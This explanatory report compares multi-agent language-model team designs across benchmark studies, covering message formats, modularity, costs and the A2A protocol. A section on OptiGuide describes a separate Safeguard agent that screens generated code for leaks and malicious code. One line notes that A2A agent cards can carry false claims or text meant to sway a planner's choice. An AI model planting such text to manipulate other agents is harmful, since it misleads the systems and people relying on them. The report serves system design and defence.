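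Fixed documents also limit what a team can do. When Wu and colleagues gave MetaGPT a maths problem, it began developing software to address the problem and usually did not solve it.

### What a program can check in a message

Suppose the fetcher in the share-price team has to report prices in this form:

```
{
  "low": 180,   "low_date": "2026-11-21",
  "high": 200,  "high_date": "2026-11-12"
}
```

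A program can check the message in three ways without a language model. It can first check that the text is valid JSON, a standard format for named fields. It can then check the message against a schema, a list of the required fields and their types, and reject a report without dates. Finally, it can require the low date to come before the high date. This message would fail the third check, and the program could send it back before the analyst calculates $4,000. But if the fetcher copied a date wrongly, the message could pass all three checks. To catch that error, the program would have to compare the message with the table that the price tool returned.

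A valid format is weak evidence that a message is correct. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on restaurant orders in 2,400 calls. Every order from the strongest model fitted the schema, but only about 80% were correct. *MASBench* (2026) describes a stricter design for simulated warehouse teams. Each message has a line with the sender's state, a line of observations and one sentence of free text, and the program rejects coordinates or quantities that the evidence does not support.

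Small models may struggle to produce the required format. A 7-billion-parameter model in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) wrote malformed JSON 30% to 40% of the time. The system then passed the broken text to the next agent, which no longer had the original question. If a run needed five valid messages in a row and failures were independent, 8% to 17% of runs would succeed. Many providers now offer modes that force output into a schema, which removes most of these failures.

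Larger models do not always benefit from strict formats either. *CypherMAS* (2026) tests whether agents route messages correctly. Free text gave a higher average success rate than strict messages with seven of 11 models and a lower one with the other four. On chains of agents, free text raised the number of model calls with Qwen3.6-27B from 549 to 1,156, because wordy requests led to extra rounds of confirmation. With GLM-5.2, it cut the calls from 1,248 to 573.

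However, structure may make a team easier to improve. In *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), automatically tuning the agents' prompts raised scores by 4.3 points with structured messages and 2.4 points with partly structured ones. These gains don't show which format gave the best final score.

### Under a planner or among peers

Role descriptions probably matter more among peers than under a planner, because a planner can put whatever a worker needs into its instruction, while peers have nobody to stop two of them from doing the same job. In Dochkina's pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, a team whose members all chose roles at once scored 0.503, compared with 0.640 for a team with a coordinator. Dochkina attributes the low score to duplicated roles. Agents that chose in turn scored 0.724, so peers can avoid duplication without fixed roles if they see what the others have done. Mao and colleagues'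 tests of DeLM are consistent with this, since hiding who was working on what slowed that team more than any other change.

Which model fills a role may matter more when one agent writes the final answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the choice of accountable agent affected the result only in that case. A developer with one expensive model and several cheap ones should therefore take the most care in choosing which model writes the answer, though a group that votes has no such role.

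Structured message formats might help peers more than planner-led teams, because when a detail is lost in a chain of handoffs, no later agent may be able to notice that it is missing. But planner-led teams lose details too. In *TeamBench*, the planner's messages contained on average 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, and only 24% appeared in the executor's tool calls and their results. The true loss is probably smaller, since an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording.

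*CypherMAS* varies both the message format and the arrangement of agents, and reports no advantage for strict formats in either design. With the small Qwen3.5-9B, using free text instead of strict messages raised the success rate from 1% to 48% in a star, where one request can carry the whole instruction. In a ring, where messages travel from neighbour to neighbour, the rate stayed near zero. Larger models from DeepSeek and GLM were almost perfect with free text, but the DeepSeek model fell to 69% with strict messages. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the team has a planner. Checking the two dates is useful in both designs, because the program can do it before the price report goes to a planner or straight to the analyst.

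## Modularity: adding, replacing and testing agents

Wu and colleagues argue that dividing a task among agents makes a system more modular, because developers can build, test and maintain each agent separately. How far this holds depends on how much information the other agents need about each one.

### What one new agent changes

Suppose a developer wants to add a date checker to the four-agent share-price team, to confirm that the low came before the high.

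| Design | What changes when the date checker joins | What a test of one agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with workers | One entry in the planner's list of workers | An instruction to send and a report to check |
| Group chat with a model-based manager | One description for the manager; everyone reads the newcomer's messages | A transcript |
| Handoffs | A handoff tool for each agent that may need a date check, and the newcomer's own list | A history, and a check on which agent it hands off to |
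| Shared workspace | The newcomer's instructions; other agents have to post work it can claim | A task queue and some files |
| Fixed flow | The steps just before and after the newcomer | The input to that step |

To add a worker to a team with a planner, the developer makes one edit, however many workers there are. If n peers can all hand off to each other, a new agent adds 2n links, and the developer has to edit all n existing agents. That is four edits for the share-price team and ten for a team of ten. Most teams need fewer links. If only the engineer should ask the new agent for date checks, one edit to an existing agent is enough.

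A group chat also needs only one new description, but the new agent's messages lengthen everyone's context. If the date checker adds five turns to a 20-turn chat, the speakers and a model-based manager read 300 × 25 × 24 = 180,000 tokens instead of 114,000, an increase of 58% for 25% more turns.

Counting edits can understate the work of adding an agent, because the new agent's description may make an existing one ambiguous. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a list of described abilities and asked which one fitted a request. Both models always chose correctly from 20 clearly different entries, but accuracy fell by 18% to 30% when the list contained ten pairs of similar entries. A planner could likewise confuse a "critic" with a "date checker", so a developer who adds the date checker may have to rewrite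 the critic's description too.

Replacing an agent should require no other edits if the new one accepts the same requests, reports in the same form, and keeps any undocumented habits that other agents depend on. For example, if the old fetcher always included dates and the new one leaves them out, the analyst's work gets worse even though its prompt has not changed. Replacement is also a problem when routing is learned. AgentNet chooses recipients by their past results, so a new agent would either be judged by its predecessor's results or start with none.

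Testing one agent is easiest under a planner, since a developer can save instructions from past runs and replay them. The agent's output will still vary, so one passing test proves little. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) recommends evaluating behaviour instead of relying on deterministic tests. A team can also fail when each agent does well alone. If a run needs five agents to succeed, and each does so 95% of the time, the run succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) when failures are independent.

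### A safety checker in OptiGuide

Wu and colleagues support their claim with applications built on AutoGen. One is the supply-chain application OptiGuide, which answers questions such as what would happen if a coffee company stopped shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2. A Commander agent directs a Writer and a Safeguard:

1. The Commander passes the question to the Writer.
2. The Writer produces code that sets shipments on that route to zero.
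3. The Commander sends the code to the Safeguard, which looks for information leaks and malicious code.
4. If the Safeguard clears the code, the Commander runs it.
5. The Writer interprets the output, for example that total cost would rise by 10.5%, and the Commander returns the answer.

If the Safeguard raises an objection or the code fails, the Commander sends the details back to the Writer. The cycle repeats until the team has an answer or runs out of time.

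Rebuilding OptiGuide with AutoGen cut the core workflow code from over 430 lines to 100. Part of the reduction came from the framework, which handles the messages and each agent's memory, and part came from merging two earlier roles, a coder and an interpreter, into the Writer, which left less to coordinate. The line count measures the effort of building the team once, but a developer replacing the Safeguard needs to know how many of the 100 lines would change.

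The Safeguard is the separate checker that detected unsafe code better than a single agent checking its own code, by 35% with GPT-3.5 and 8% with GPT-4. Half of the 100 test tasks were safe and half unsafe, and the measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged programs that are unsafe, and R is the share of unsafe programs that the checker flags. Wu and colleagues suggest that keeping each agent's memory separate prevents shortcuts, which would explain why an agent judges code it has just written poorly. This is good evidence for using an independent checker, although both models date from 2023.

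### A grounding agent in ALFWorld

In the ALFWorld benchmark, an agent uses text commands to carry out simulated household tasks, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. Wu and colleagues began with an assistant that proposed actions and an executor that performed them and reported the results. The assistant often got stuck, for instance because it confused finding an object with picking it up.

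The researchers studied failed attempts and wrote down the common-sense facts that the assistant lacked, such as the need to take an object before examining it. A third agent, the grounding agent, supplied these facts at the start of each task and whenever the assistant proposed the same action three times in a row. The table shows the average success rate in percent over three attempts at 134 tasks. ReAct is a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions.

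| Method | Pick | Clean | Heat | Cool | Look | Pick two | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63 | 52 | 48 | 71 | 61 | 24 | 54 |
| Two agents | 61 | 58 | 57 | 67 | 50 | 19 | 54 |
| Three agents | 79 | 64 | 70 | 76 | 78 | 41 | 69 |

Adding the grounding agent improved results on every type of task and raised the number solved by about 20 of the 134 on average. But Wu and colleagues did not try putting the same facts in the assistant's own instructions, which might have worked equally well. And if the failed attempts came from the 134 test tasks, the researchers wrote the facts after seeing the test tasks.

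Both applications have a fixed flow. The Commander always consults the Safeguard, and a simple rule triggers the grounding agent. The developers therefore didn't have to get other agents to call the new agent at the right time, which is the step where planners and peers differ most. Neither case compares a planner with peers, so the results show that adding a specialist can help, but not which design makes adding one easier.

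### Skills instead of agents

A single agent can now load the instructions that a specialist agent would have had. Anthropic introduced a format for this, Agent Skills, and published it as an open specification that several tools support. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent sees a short description of every skill but reads a skill's full instructions only when it chooses that skill. Adding date checks therefore takes one new folder, much as it takes one new entry in a planner's list.

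A developer can test a skill by running the same tasks with and without it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, although it fell on 13 tasks. The pass rate rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills and by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. On three of the combinations, agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with no skills.

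SkillsBench does not compare skills with teams, but Li's study does. It turned three small teams of three or four agents into single agents that did all the steps in one model call:

| Task | Accuracy, team | Accuracy, one agent | Tokens, team | Tokens, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| Writing code | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

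The single agents used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half the time. The coding result is weak because the test checked only for valid syntax. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and none of the tasks needed outside tools.

According to Li, one agent can reproduce a team only if the agents can take turns without losing information, all see the same history and all use the same model. Debates and teams whose members have private information don't meet these conditions. The ALFWorld grounding agent probably would, since it only adds facts to the conversation. OptiGuide's Safeguard might not, because Wu and colleagues attribute its value to its separate memory. They also tested a single agent that both wrote and checked code, which is close to what a developer would get by turning the Safeguard into a skill. It detected unsafe code less well than the separate Safeguard.

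Skills also run into a limit on how many a model can choose from. Li fitted selection accuracy to the curve

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with few skills, κ is the number at which accuracy halves and γ sets how steeply it falls. With the fitted values for GPT-4o-mini (α ≈ 0.97, κ = 91.8 and γ = 1.72), the model picks the right skill about 90% of the time from 20, 72% from 50 and 20% from 200. Sorting the skills into categories and choosing a category first helped. Newer models may cope with longer lists, and in SkillsBench, where each task came with only a few skills, finding them was usually not the problem.

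A developer can also run the same folder in a separate context. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence et al., 2026) compared two ways of running a skill on 64 SkillsBench tasks, in which either the main agent loaded the instructions or a helper received them in a fresh context and returned only its result. With the original skills, which rarely specified their inputs and outputs, loading the instructions worked as well as using helpers or better for every model. With new skills that did specify them, helpers did better, especially for small models, but used substantially more tokens. The researchers derived the new skills from successful runs on the same tasks, which probably inflated both methods' scores but leaves the comparison fair.

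For date checks, such a contract could specify a table of dated prices as input and the best valid pair of trades as output. A developer could then run the checks as a skill or a worker without rewriting them. The contract seems to matter more for modularity than whether the specialist is a separate agent.

An existing team's instructions may not all be worth keeping. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) converted published data-analysis workflows into skills, separating their tools and background knowledge from their rules about the order of steps. On one set of causal estimation problems, keeping the rules improved the choice of statistical method by 19.6 points on a normalised scale but made the numerical estimates 10.3 points worse. Across 11 datasets, the converted agents ran 2.4 to 17.7 times as fast as the original workflows and did better on five of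 six combined measures. However, a plain agent with no skill also beat the original workflow on several datasets, so the conversion explains only part of the improvement.

### Agents from different vendors

Skills and worker lists assume that one developer can edit the whole team. A bank that wants to use a data vendor's price agent cannot change that agent's prompt. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google developed, lets such agents work together over the web. (The Model Context Protocol, a separate standard, connects agents to tools.) The Agentic AI Foundation, which A2A joined in August 2026, lists four things that the protocol standardises:

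| Object | What it contains | Share-price example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | The agent's abilities, its address and how to log in | An agent that supplies daily share prices |
| Task | A unit of work with an ID, a state and a history | Get 30 days of Apple prices |
| Message | Text, files, links or structured data | A question about which prices to use |
| Artifact | What the task produced | A table of dated prices |

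The bank's agent reads the vendor's card at a standard web address and sends a message. According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), the vendor's agent can reply at once or open a task and return its ID. A task can pause for more input, so the vendor's agent could ask whether the bank wants closing prices or the lowest trades. The task ends as completed, cancelled, failed or rejected.

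The bank never sees the vendor's model, tools, memory or plan. This makes replacement easier, because the vendor can change its model without telling the bank, and the bank can switch to another vendor's card. But A2A does not fix the columns of the price table, so the bank still needs its own schema to check that the new table has dates.

The protocol also leaves most of the coordination to the designer, who could have one planner send tasks to all the other agents or let each agent both send and receive tasks as a peer. A task marked "completed" has finished, but the bank still has to decide whether to accept the result and whether to trust the card. Authentication is optional, and *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that even a correctly signed card can contain false claims about an agent's abilities, or text meant to influence a planner's choice.

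Software support doesn't remove these decisions. Microsoft Agent Framework can make an existing agent available through A2A, but the developer's application still handles routing, permissions and storage (van Valkenburg, 2026, *Introducing agent and workflow channels*). In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, describe similar gaps. They moved three specialists out of their assistant's main program and used A2A to avoid designing a separate interface for each. They would choose A2A again, even though it did not pass on who was asking or enough about the sources for a second person to check the answer.

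Changes to the standard can also break a team of agents. Version 0.3, released in July 2025, moved the card to a new address, and version 1.0 renamed the commands and task states. An agent written from an early tutorial may look for a card in the wrong place. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) reported in November that only five of 22 AI firms used the protocol, so many developers will still have to write their own connection to a vendor's agent.

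## Task success and cost in controlled comparisons

A controlled comparison of planners and peers keeps the model, tools, prompts and budget the same and changes only how the agents coordinate. Kim and colleagues did this with nine models and six benchmarks. On average, teams with a planner solved 46.3% of the tasks, teams of peers 47.7% and single agents 46.6%. The averages are close because teams did much better than a single agent on some benchmarks and much worse on others.

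### How the scaling study works

The first version of the study appeared in December 2025 and covered four benchmarks. The April 2026 revision added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Some effects that were statistically significant with four benchmarks are no longer significant with six, but figures from the first version still circulate.

| Benchmark | What the agents do | Tasks per configuration |
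|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find and combine information from several websites | 100 |
| Finance Agent | Answer questions at the level of a junior financial analyst | 50 |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in the video game Minecraft from a given inventory | 100 |
| Workbench | Handle office tasks such as email and calendars | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work in a command line | 20 |

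A configuration is one combination of benchmark, model and design. There are five designs and nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the first four benchmarks give 180 configurations. Anthropic withdrew the oldest of its three models in February 2026, which left eight models for the two newer benchmarks. Those benchmarks add 80 configurations, for a total of 260.

The designs compared are a single agent, independent agents, a star with a central planner, an all-to-all debate, and a hybrid of the star and the debate. Every team has three workers. The planner can direct them for up to five rounds. The debaters exchange answers for three rounds and then vote.

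Kim and colleagues report that they matched the designs' budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. The match may not be exact, because their implementation notes list different step limits: 10 for a single agent, 27 for a debate (3 agents × 3 rounds × 3 steps), and 45 for a planner's workers (3 × 5 × 3). But single agents used only 7.2 turns on average, so their lower limit may seldom have mattered.

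The scaling study's budget of 4,800 tokens is also small. If three workers share it equally, each has 1,600 tokens, or a little over 1,000 words of reasoning. In Mao and colleagues' tests of a shared workspace, a single agent cost about $9 to $20 per task, which pays for far more text. The scaling study therefore shows how teams perform when they can write very little, and its results may not carry over to work that lasts for hours.

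| | Single agent | Independent agents | Debate | Planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.466 | 0.370 | 0.477 | 0.463 | 0.452 |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Coordination overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Success per 1,000 tokens, as reported | 67.7 | 42.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

The mean success rates probably leave out the two newer benchmarks, since the means for the single agent (0.466) and the planner (0.463) exactly match their averages over the first four. With all six benchmarks weighted equally, the single agent averages 0.455, the debate 0.461 and the planner 0.439. The order stays the same, but the planner falls a little further behind.

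### Gains and losses by task

The next table shows success rates on four of the benchmarks, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Planner | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 0.349 | 0.631 (+80.8%) | 0.609 (+74.5%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.318 | 0.319 (+0.2%) | 0.347 (+9.2%) |
| PlanCraft | 0.568 | 0.282 (−50.3%) | 0.332 (−41.5%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.522 | 0.506 (−3.1%) | 0.494 (−5.4%) |

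The percentage gains are relative to the single agent's score, so small differences look large when that score is low. The debate's 9.2% gain on BrowseComp-Plus is three more tasks in every 100, and the planner's 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is 28 more.

Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to explain why Finance Agent and PlanCraft differ so much. A question about a merger divides naturally among workers. One can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. The planner then combines their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources one at a time and did not examine any of them in enough depth.

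Making a diorite wall in PlanCraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite into place, and craft. The planner assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes a single step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third worker had useful work. The messages between them used tokens that a single agent could have spent on the task. The share-price task, which is also sequential, is closer to PlanCraft than to Finance Agent.

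The choice between a planner and a debate mattered much less than the task. Their success rates differed by no more than five percentage points on any of the six benchmarks. The debate did better on four, including Workbench and Terminal-Bench, and the planner did better on Finance Agent and SWE-bench Verified. The planner's 2.2-point lead on Finance Agent is about one question in 50. By contrast, switching from a single agent to a planner-led team lowered the success rate by 29 points on PlanCraft and raised it by 28 on Finance Agent, with the other benchmarks in between.

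### What the extra turns cost

A team with a central planner took 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent to reach nearly the same average score, and a debate took 3.6 times as many. Success per 1,000 tokens fell by a factor of 3.1 with the planner and 2.8 with the debate.

Only these ratios are usable, because a single agent that spends 4,800 tokens on a task and succeeds 46.6% of the time solves about 0.1 tasks per 1,000 tokens, not 67.7. The ratios are also hard to reconcile with the matched budgets. If a planner's team and a single agent used the same number of tokens and solved the same share of tasks, their success per token would be equal. The teams must have used more tokens than the matched count includes, perhaps because it leaves out the messages that agents read. Kim and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's token budget.

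They also fitted a curve to the number of turns T that n agents take:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The fit gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, the last of which is 22 times what a single agent needed. It uses averages for the designs, whose teams are all small, so the figure for ten agents is an extrapolation. In a separate test with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in debates, and its planner-led teams gained little beyond five agents.

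Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus. A developer might use such a team to save money, for example by combining an expensive planner with cheap workers. On average, planner-led mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. A GPT-5 planner with GPT-5-nano workers scored 0.19, compared with 0.34 when every agent was GPT-5. A GPT-5-nano planner with GPT-5 workers scored 0.21. In the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families alike, strong workers under a weak planner did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one. Mixed debates scored 2.0 points higher than debates among copies of the stronger model, but on 100 tasks a difference that small could be due to chance.

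### The 45% threshold

The best-known finding of the study is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. It comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations. The equation predicts success from the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. In simplified form, the part that determines whether more agents help is:

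effect of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × b

Here b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect turns negative when b exceeds 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The two extreme benchmarks fit this threshold, as the single agent scored 56.8% on PlanCraft, where teams did badly, and 34.9% on Finance Agent, where teams did well.

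The position of the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient is exactly right, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The second coefficient also loses significance at the usual 0.05 level in both of the study's robustness checks. Results from the same benchmark resemble each other, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide much less independent evidence than 260 separate experiments. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. When they instead corrected for testing 19 effects at once, it rose to 0.084.

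The direct effect of the single agent's score passes both checks, and Kim and colleagues treat it as confirmation of the threshold. But its coefficient is positive (0.250), which means only that all designs tend to do better where a single agent does well. It isn't evidence that teams stop being worthwhile there.

Chance can produce the same pattern. If a single agent gets lucky on a small set of tasks, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down, so high baselines coincide with small gains even if coordination has no effect. This matters most on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each score comes from 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

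Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on those two benchmarks. Their results table gives this figure if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams in each case, which favours teams. The single agent scored below 45% in nine cases. The planner's team beat it in only five of those nine, and the debate also beat it in only five.

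The full equation predicts success only slightly better than one with just model capability, number of tools and number of agents. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, meaning that it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit, while the simpler equation's is 0.360. The other 16 parameters add so little partly because Kim and colleagues used a single value of overhead, redundancy and so on for each design. With only five values of each, the equation can't separate the effect of overhead from that of anything else that differs between the designs.

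It does better at ranking the designs, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it failed to do so for newer models. Kim and colleagues used it to predict the scores of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Design | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.521 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
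| Planner | 0.480 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Debate | 0.496 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Hybrid | 0.560 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The equation ranked the hybrid first each time, but the hybrid never won. It also ranked the single agent above the planner and the debate, although both beat the single agent with all three models. The planner and the debate each beat the other once and tied once. The 45% rule is therefore a reason for developers to measure a single agent first, and they should then test a team too.

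### Peers that pass work on

In the scaling study, "decentralised" means a debate with voting, which incurs the cost of three attempts at the whole task and gains nothing from dividing the work. In most peer-to-peer systems that developers build with AutoGen's Swarm or a shared workspace, agents specialise and only one does each part. The study has no results for these systems.

*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to handoffs. When an agent finishes its part, it posts a short summary to a shared chat and names the next agent, choosing from at most three that the developer allows. In the team of three, a solver does the task, a tester sends the work back or passes it on, and a summariser finishes. The team of five adds an agent that explores the files first and one that gives final approval. The team of seven also separates planning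 the subtasks from carrying them out.

They ran these teams and a single agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Agents | Solved by GPT-5-mini | Extra output tokens with GPT-5-mini, as a multiple of the single agent's | Solved by GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | None | 9.7% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 1.0 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 1.4 | 10.5% |
| 7 | 31.5% | 3.2 | 10.5% |

With GPT-5-mini, a team of five agents solved about five more tasks than a single agent. The weaker GPT-5-nano gained almost nothing from any team, even though its teams also used more tokens. The team of seven did worse mainly because it was slow. With GPT-5-mini, the benchmark's time limit cut off about 50 of its attempts per run, compared with about three for the single agent.

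These gains are weaker evidence for peers than they look. The team used more tokens than the single agent, which with the same budget could have caught up by trying again or checking its own work. The agents also made little use of their freedom to choose. In about 70% of GPT-5-mini's attempts with three or five agents, no agent sent work back, and the team followed the shortest path the developer had laid out. Finally, fewer than half of the tasks that any team solved at least once were solved every time, so a difference of five tasks could change from one set of runs to the next.

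*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared two planner-led designs, a star with one planner and a tree in which planners direct other planners, with two peer designs. The peer designs were a graph, where connected agents can talk to each other, and a chain, where each agent passes its result to the next. The agents wrote research proposals, which a language model graded. The graph got the best grades and used tokens efficiently. The star's grades were similar, while the tree had the lowest grades and high token use. Adding a layer of planners therefore did more harm than using one planner instead of none.

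Scores on the same benchmark varied widely with the choice of model. On research proposals, they ranged from 70.2 out of 100 with GPT-3.5 to 84.1 with GPT-4o-mini. On building tasks in Minecraft, they ranged from 0.2 with Llama 3.1 70B to 33.6. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score on those tasks (75.0), which a language model assigned after reading the agents' plans and messages.

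Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to seven, and one of their measures fell as teams grew. It is the average share of milestones that each agent contributed to:

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

N is the number of agents, M is the number of milestones and n₁ is the number of milestones the first agent contributed to. If a task has five milestones, a single agent that reaches all five has a KPI of 1, while five agents that reach one each have a KPI of 5 / (5 × 5) = 0.2 for the same work. The fall in KPI therefore mostly reflects the division of labour. The quality of the finished proposals rose slowly with team size, which fits the small gains in the other studies.

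### Fifteen settings between a planner and AgentNet

In an October 2026 study, Peng and colleagues compared a planner with a peer network that divides its work. They used one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and five agents that differ only in their listed skills. At d = 0 on their scale, a planner writes a short plan, picks an agent for each step, reviews the result and can order the step again. At d = 1, AgentNet receives the whole request. In the thirteen settings in between, a coordinator splits the request first.

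The comparison covered six cases, most of them run three times. BBH is a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, AIME is a mathematics competition, MMLU-Pro and RBench-T cover academic subjects, and SMFR asks about investors' share trades. In five of the cases, AgentNet had trained on 634 BBH questions separate from the test questions. In the sixth, it trained on MMLU-Pro questions and was then tested on MMLU-Pro.

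The intermediate settings' wins in five of the six cases sound like an argument for mixing planners and peers, but two of these settings involve practically no mixing. At d = 0.0001, the coordinator splits the request finely and nearly every piece goes to the planner's team. At d = 0.5, it splits the request equally finely and every piece goes to AgentNet. Comparing them shows the effect of who is in charge when the split is the same:

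| Case | Whole task: planner | Whole task: AgentNet | Split finely: planner | Split finely: AgentNet | Best intermediate setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.217 | 0.953 | 0.750 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| AIME | 0.619 | 0.481 | 0.600 | 0.581 | 0.667 |
| MMLU-Pro, trained on BBH | 0.662 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| MMLU-Pro, trained on MMLU-Pro | 0.705 | 0.643 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.848 |
| RBench-T | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.633 | 0.698 | 0.730 |
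| SMFR | 0.243 | 0.042 | 0.411 | 0.344 | 0.411 |

On BBH, the planner scores 0.217 when it receives whole questions, against AgentNet's 0.953. When the coordinator splits the questions first, the planner's team scores 0.750, so central control does not explain most of the gap. Averaged over the six cases, the gap between the planner and AgentNet is 0.22 on whole tasks and 0.05 on finely split ones. A planner is supposed to split tasks itself, but this one's instructions tell it to prefer a single step, which may also help explain its low score on whole questions.

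When a task is split, a coordinator also assembles the final answer from the pieces, in a format that depends on the benchmark. A score of 0.217 from a model that can reach 0.750 on the same questions might therefore come from badly formatted answers as much as from bad reasoning. Peng and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of the split, and that their results do not show that mixing causes the gains.

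The count of five wins out of six also overstates the advantage of the intermediate settings, because there are 13 of them and only two ends. If all 15 were equally good, one of the 13 would usually score highest by chance. In the MMLU-Pro case with BBH training, the best intermediate setting scored 0.856 and AgentNet scored 0.841, but AgentNet's own runs ranged from 0.821 to 0.857. The lead of 0.17 on RBench-T is too large to be due to chance, but splitting the task could account for much of it.

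The study gives clearer evidence on variance between runs, which was higher in all six cases when the coordinator made larger pieces, by factors of 1.1 to 4.0. Peng and colleagues think that a larger piece leaves more choices to the agents that receive it, so small differences in wording can lead to different results. The least predictable result came from AgentNet working on whole MMLU-Pro questions after training on MMLU-Pro. It scored 0.46 in one run and 0.82 in the other, so a single run could have given a developer either a favorable or an unfavorable view of peer coordination.

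Peng and colleagues' summaries record accuracy but not token use, so we can't tell from the study what any setting costs. The coordinator makes calls to split the request and assemble the answer, in addition to the calls that the planner or AgentNet makes.

### Five attempts and a vote

A single agent can also use a larger budget by answering several times. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares six systems that design their own agent teams with one model that answers each question five times, keeping the most common answer. The six systems use central coordination, so the study has no results for peer-to-peer teams. The table shows the results with GPT-5. Costs are totals for the whole test, including the search for a team design.

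| Benchmark | Five attempts and a vote | Best of the six team systems | Most expensive team system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 | 85.2%, $832 |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repair) | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 | 45.5%, $998 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 | 71.6%, $1,370 |
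| SMFR | 57.0%, $478 | 63.0%, $910 | 33.8%, $9,239 |

The paper's summary states that automatically designed teams consistently do worse than the vote at up to ten times the cost, but the detailed results are more mixed. The best team did better than the vote on SMFR and HLE-Maths. Another team system scored 37.6% on HLE-Maths for $147, only $31 more than the vote. On the science questions and the software repairs, the best team cost slightly less than the vote and was nearly as accurate. But a developer would have to know in advance which of the six systems to use, and the wrong choice could cost 20 times as much for a worse result.

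Running an agent five times and taking a vote is a simple multi-agent design, with no planner and no messages. In Jwalapuram and colleagues' study, it raised GPT-5's score on software repairs from 43.9% to 57.1%. But in the scaling study, independent agents did worse than a single agent (0.370 against 0.466), because the collector only joined their outputs. Absolute scores are not comparable between the studies. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored above 80% in Jwalapuram and colleagues' study, while the single agents in the scaling study averaged 31.8%.

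Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined how the teams worked and found that many amounted to the same vote. In one system, DyLAN, agents running on GPT-5 immediately agreed unanimously on over 90% of the questions, so they had nothing to discuss. AFlow searches for good workflows, and in seven of 14 cases the one it selected ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven did worse than the plain vote.

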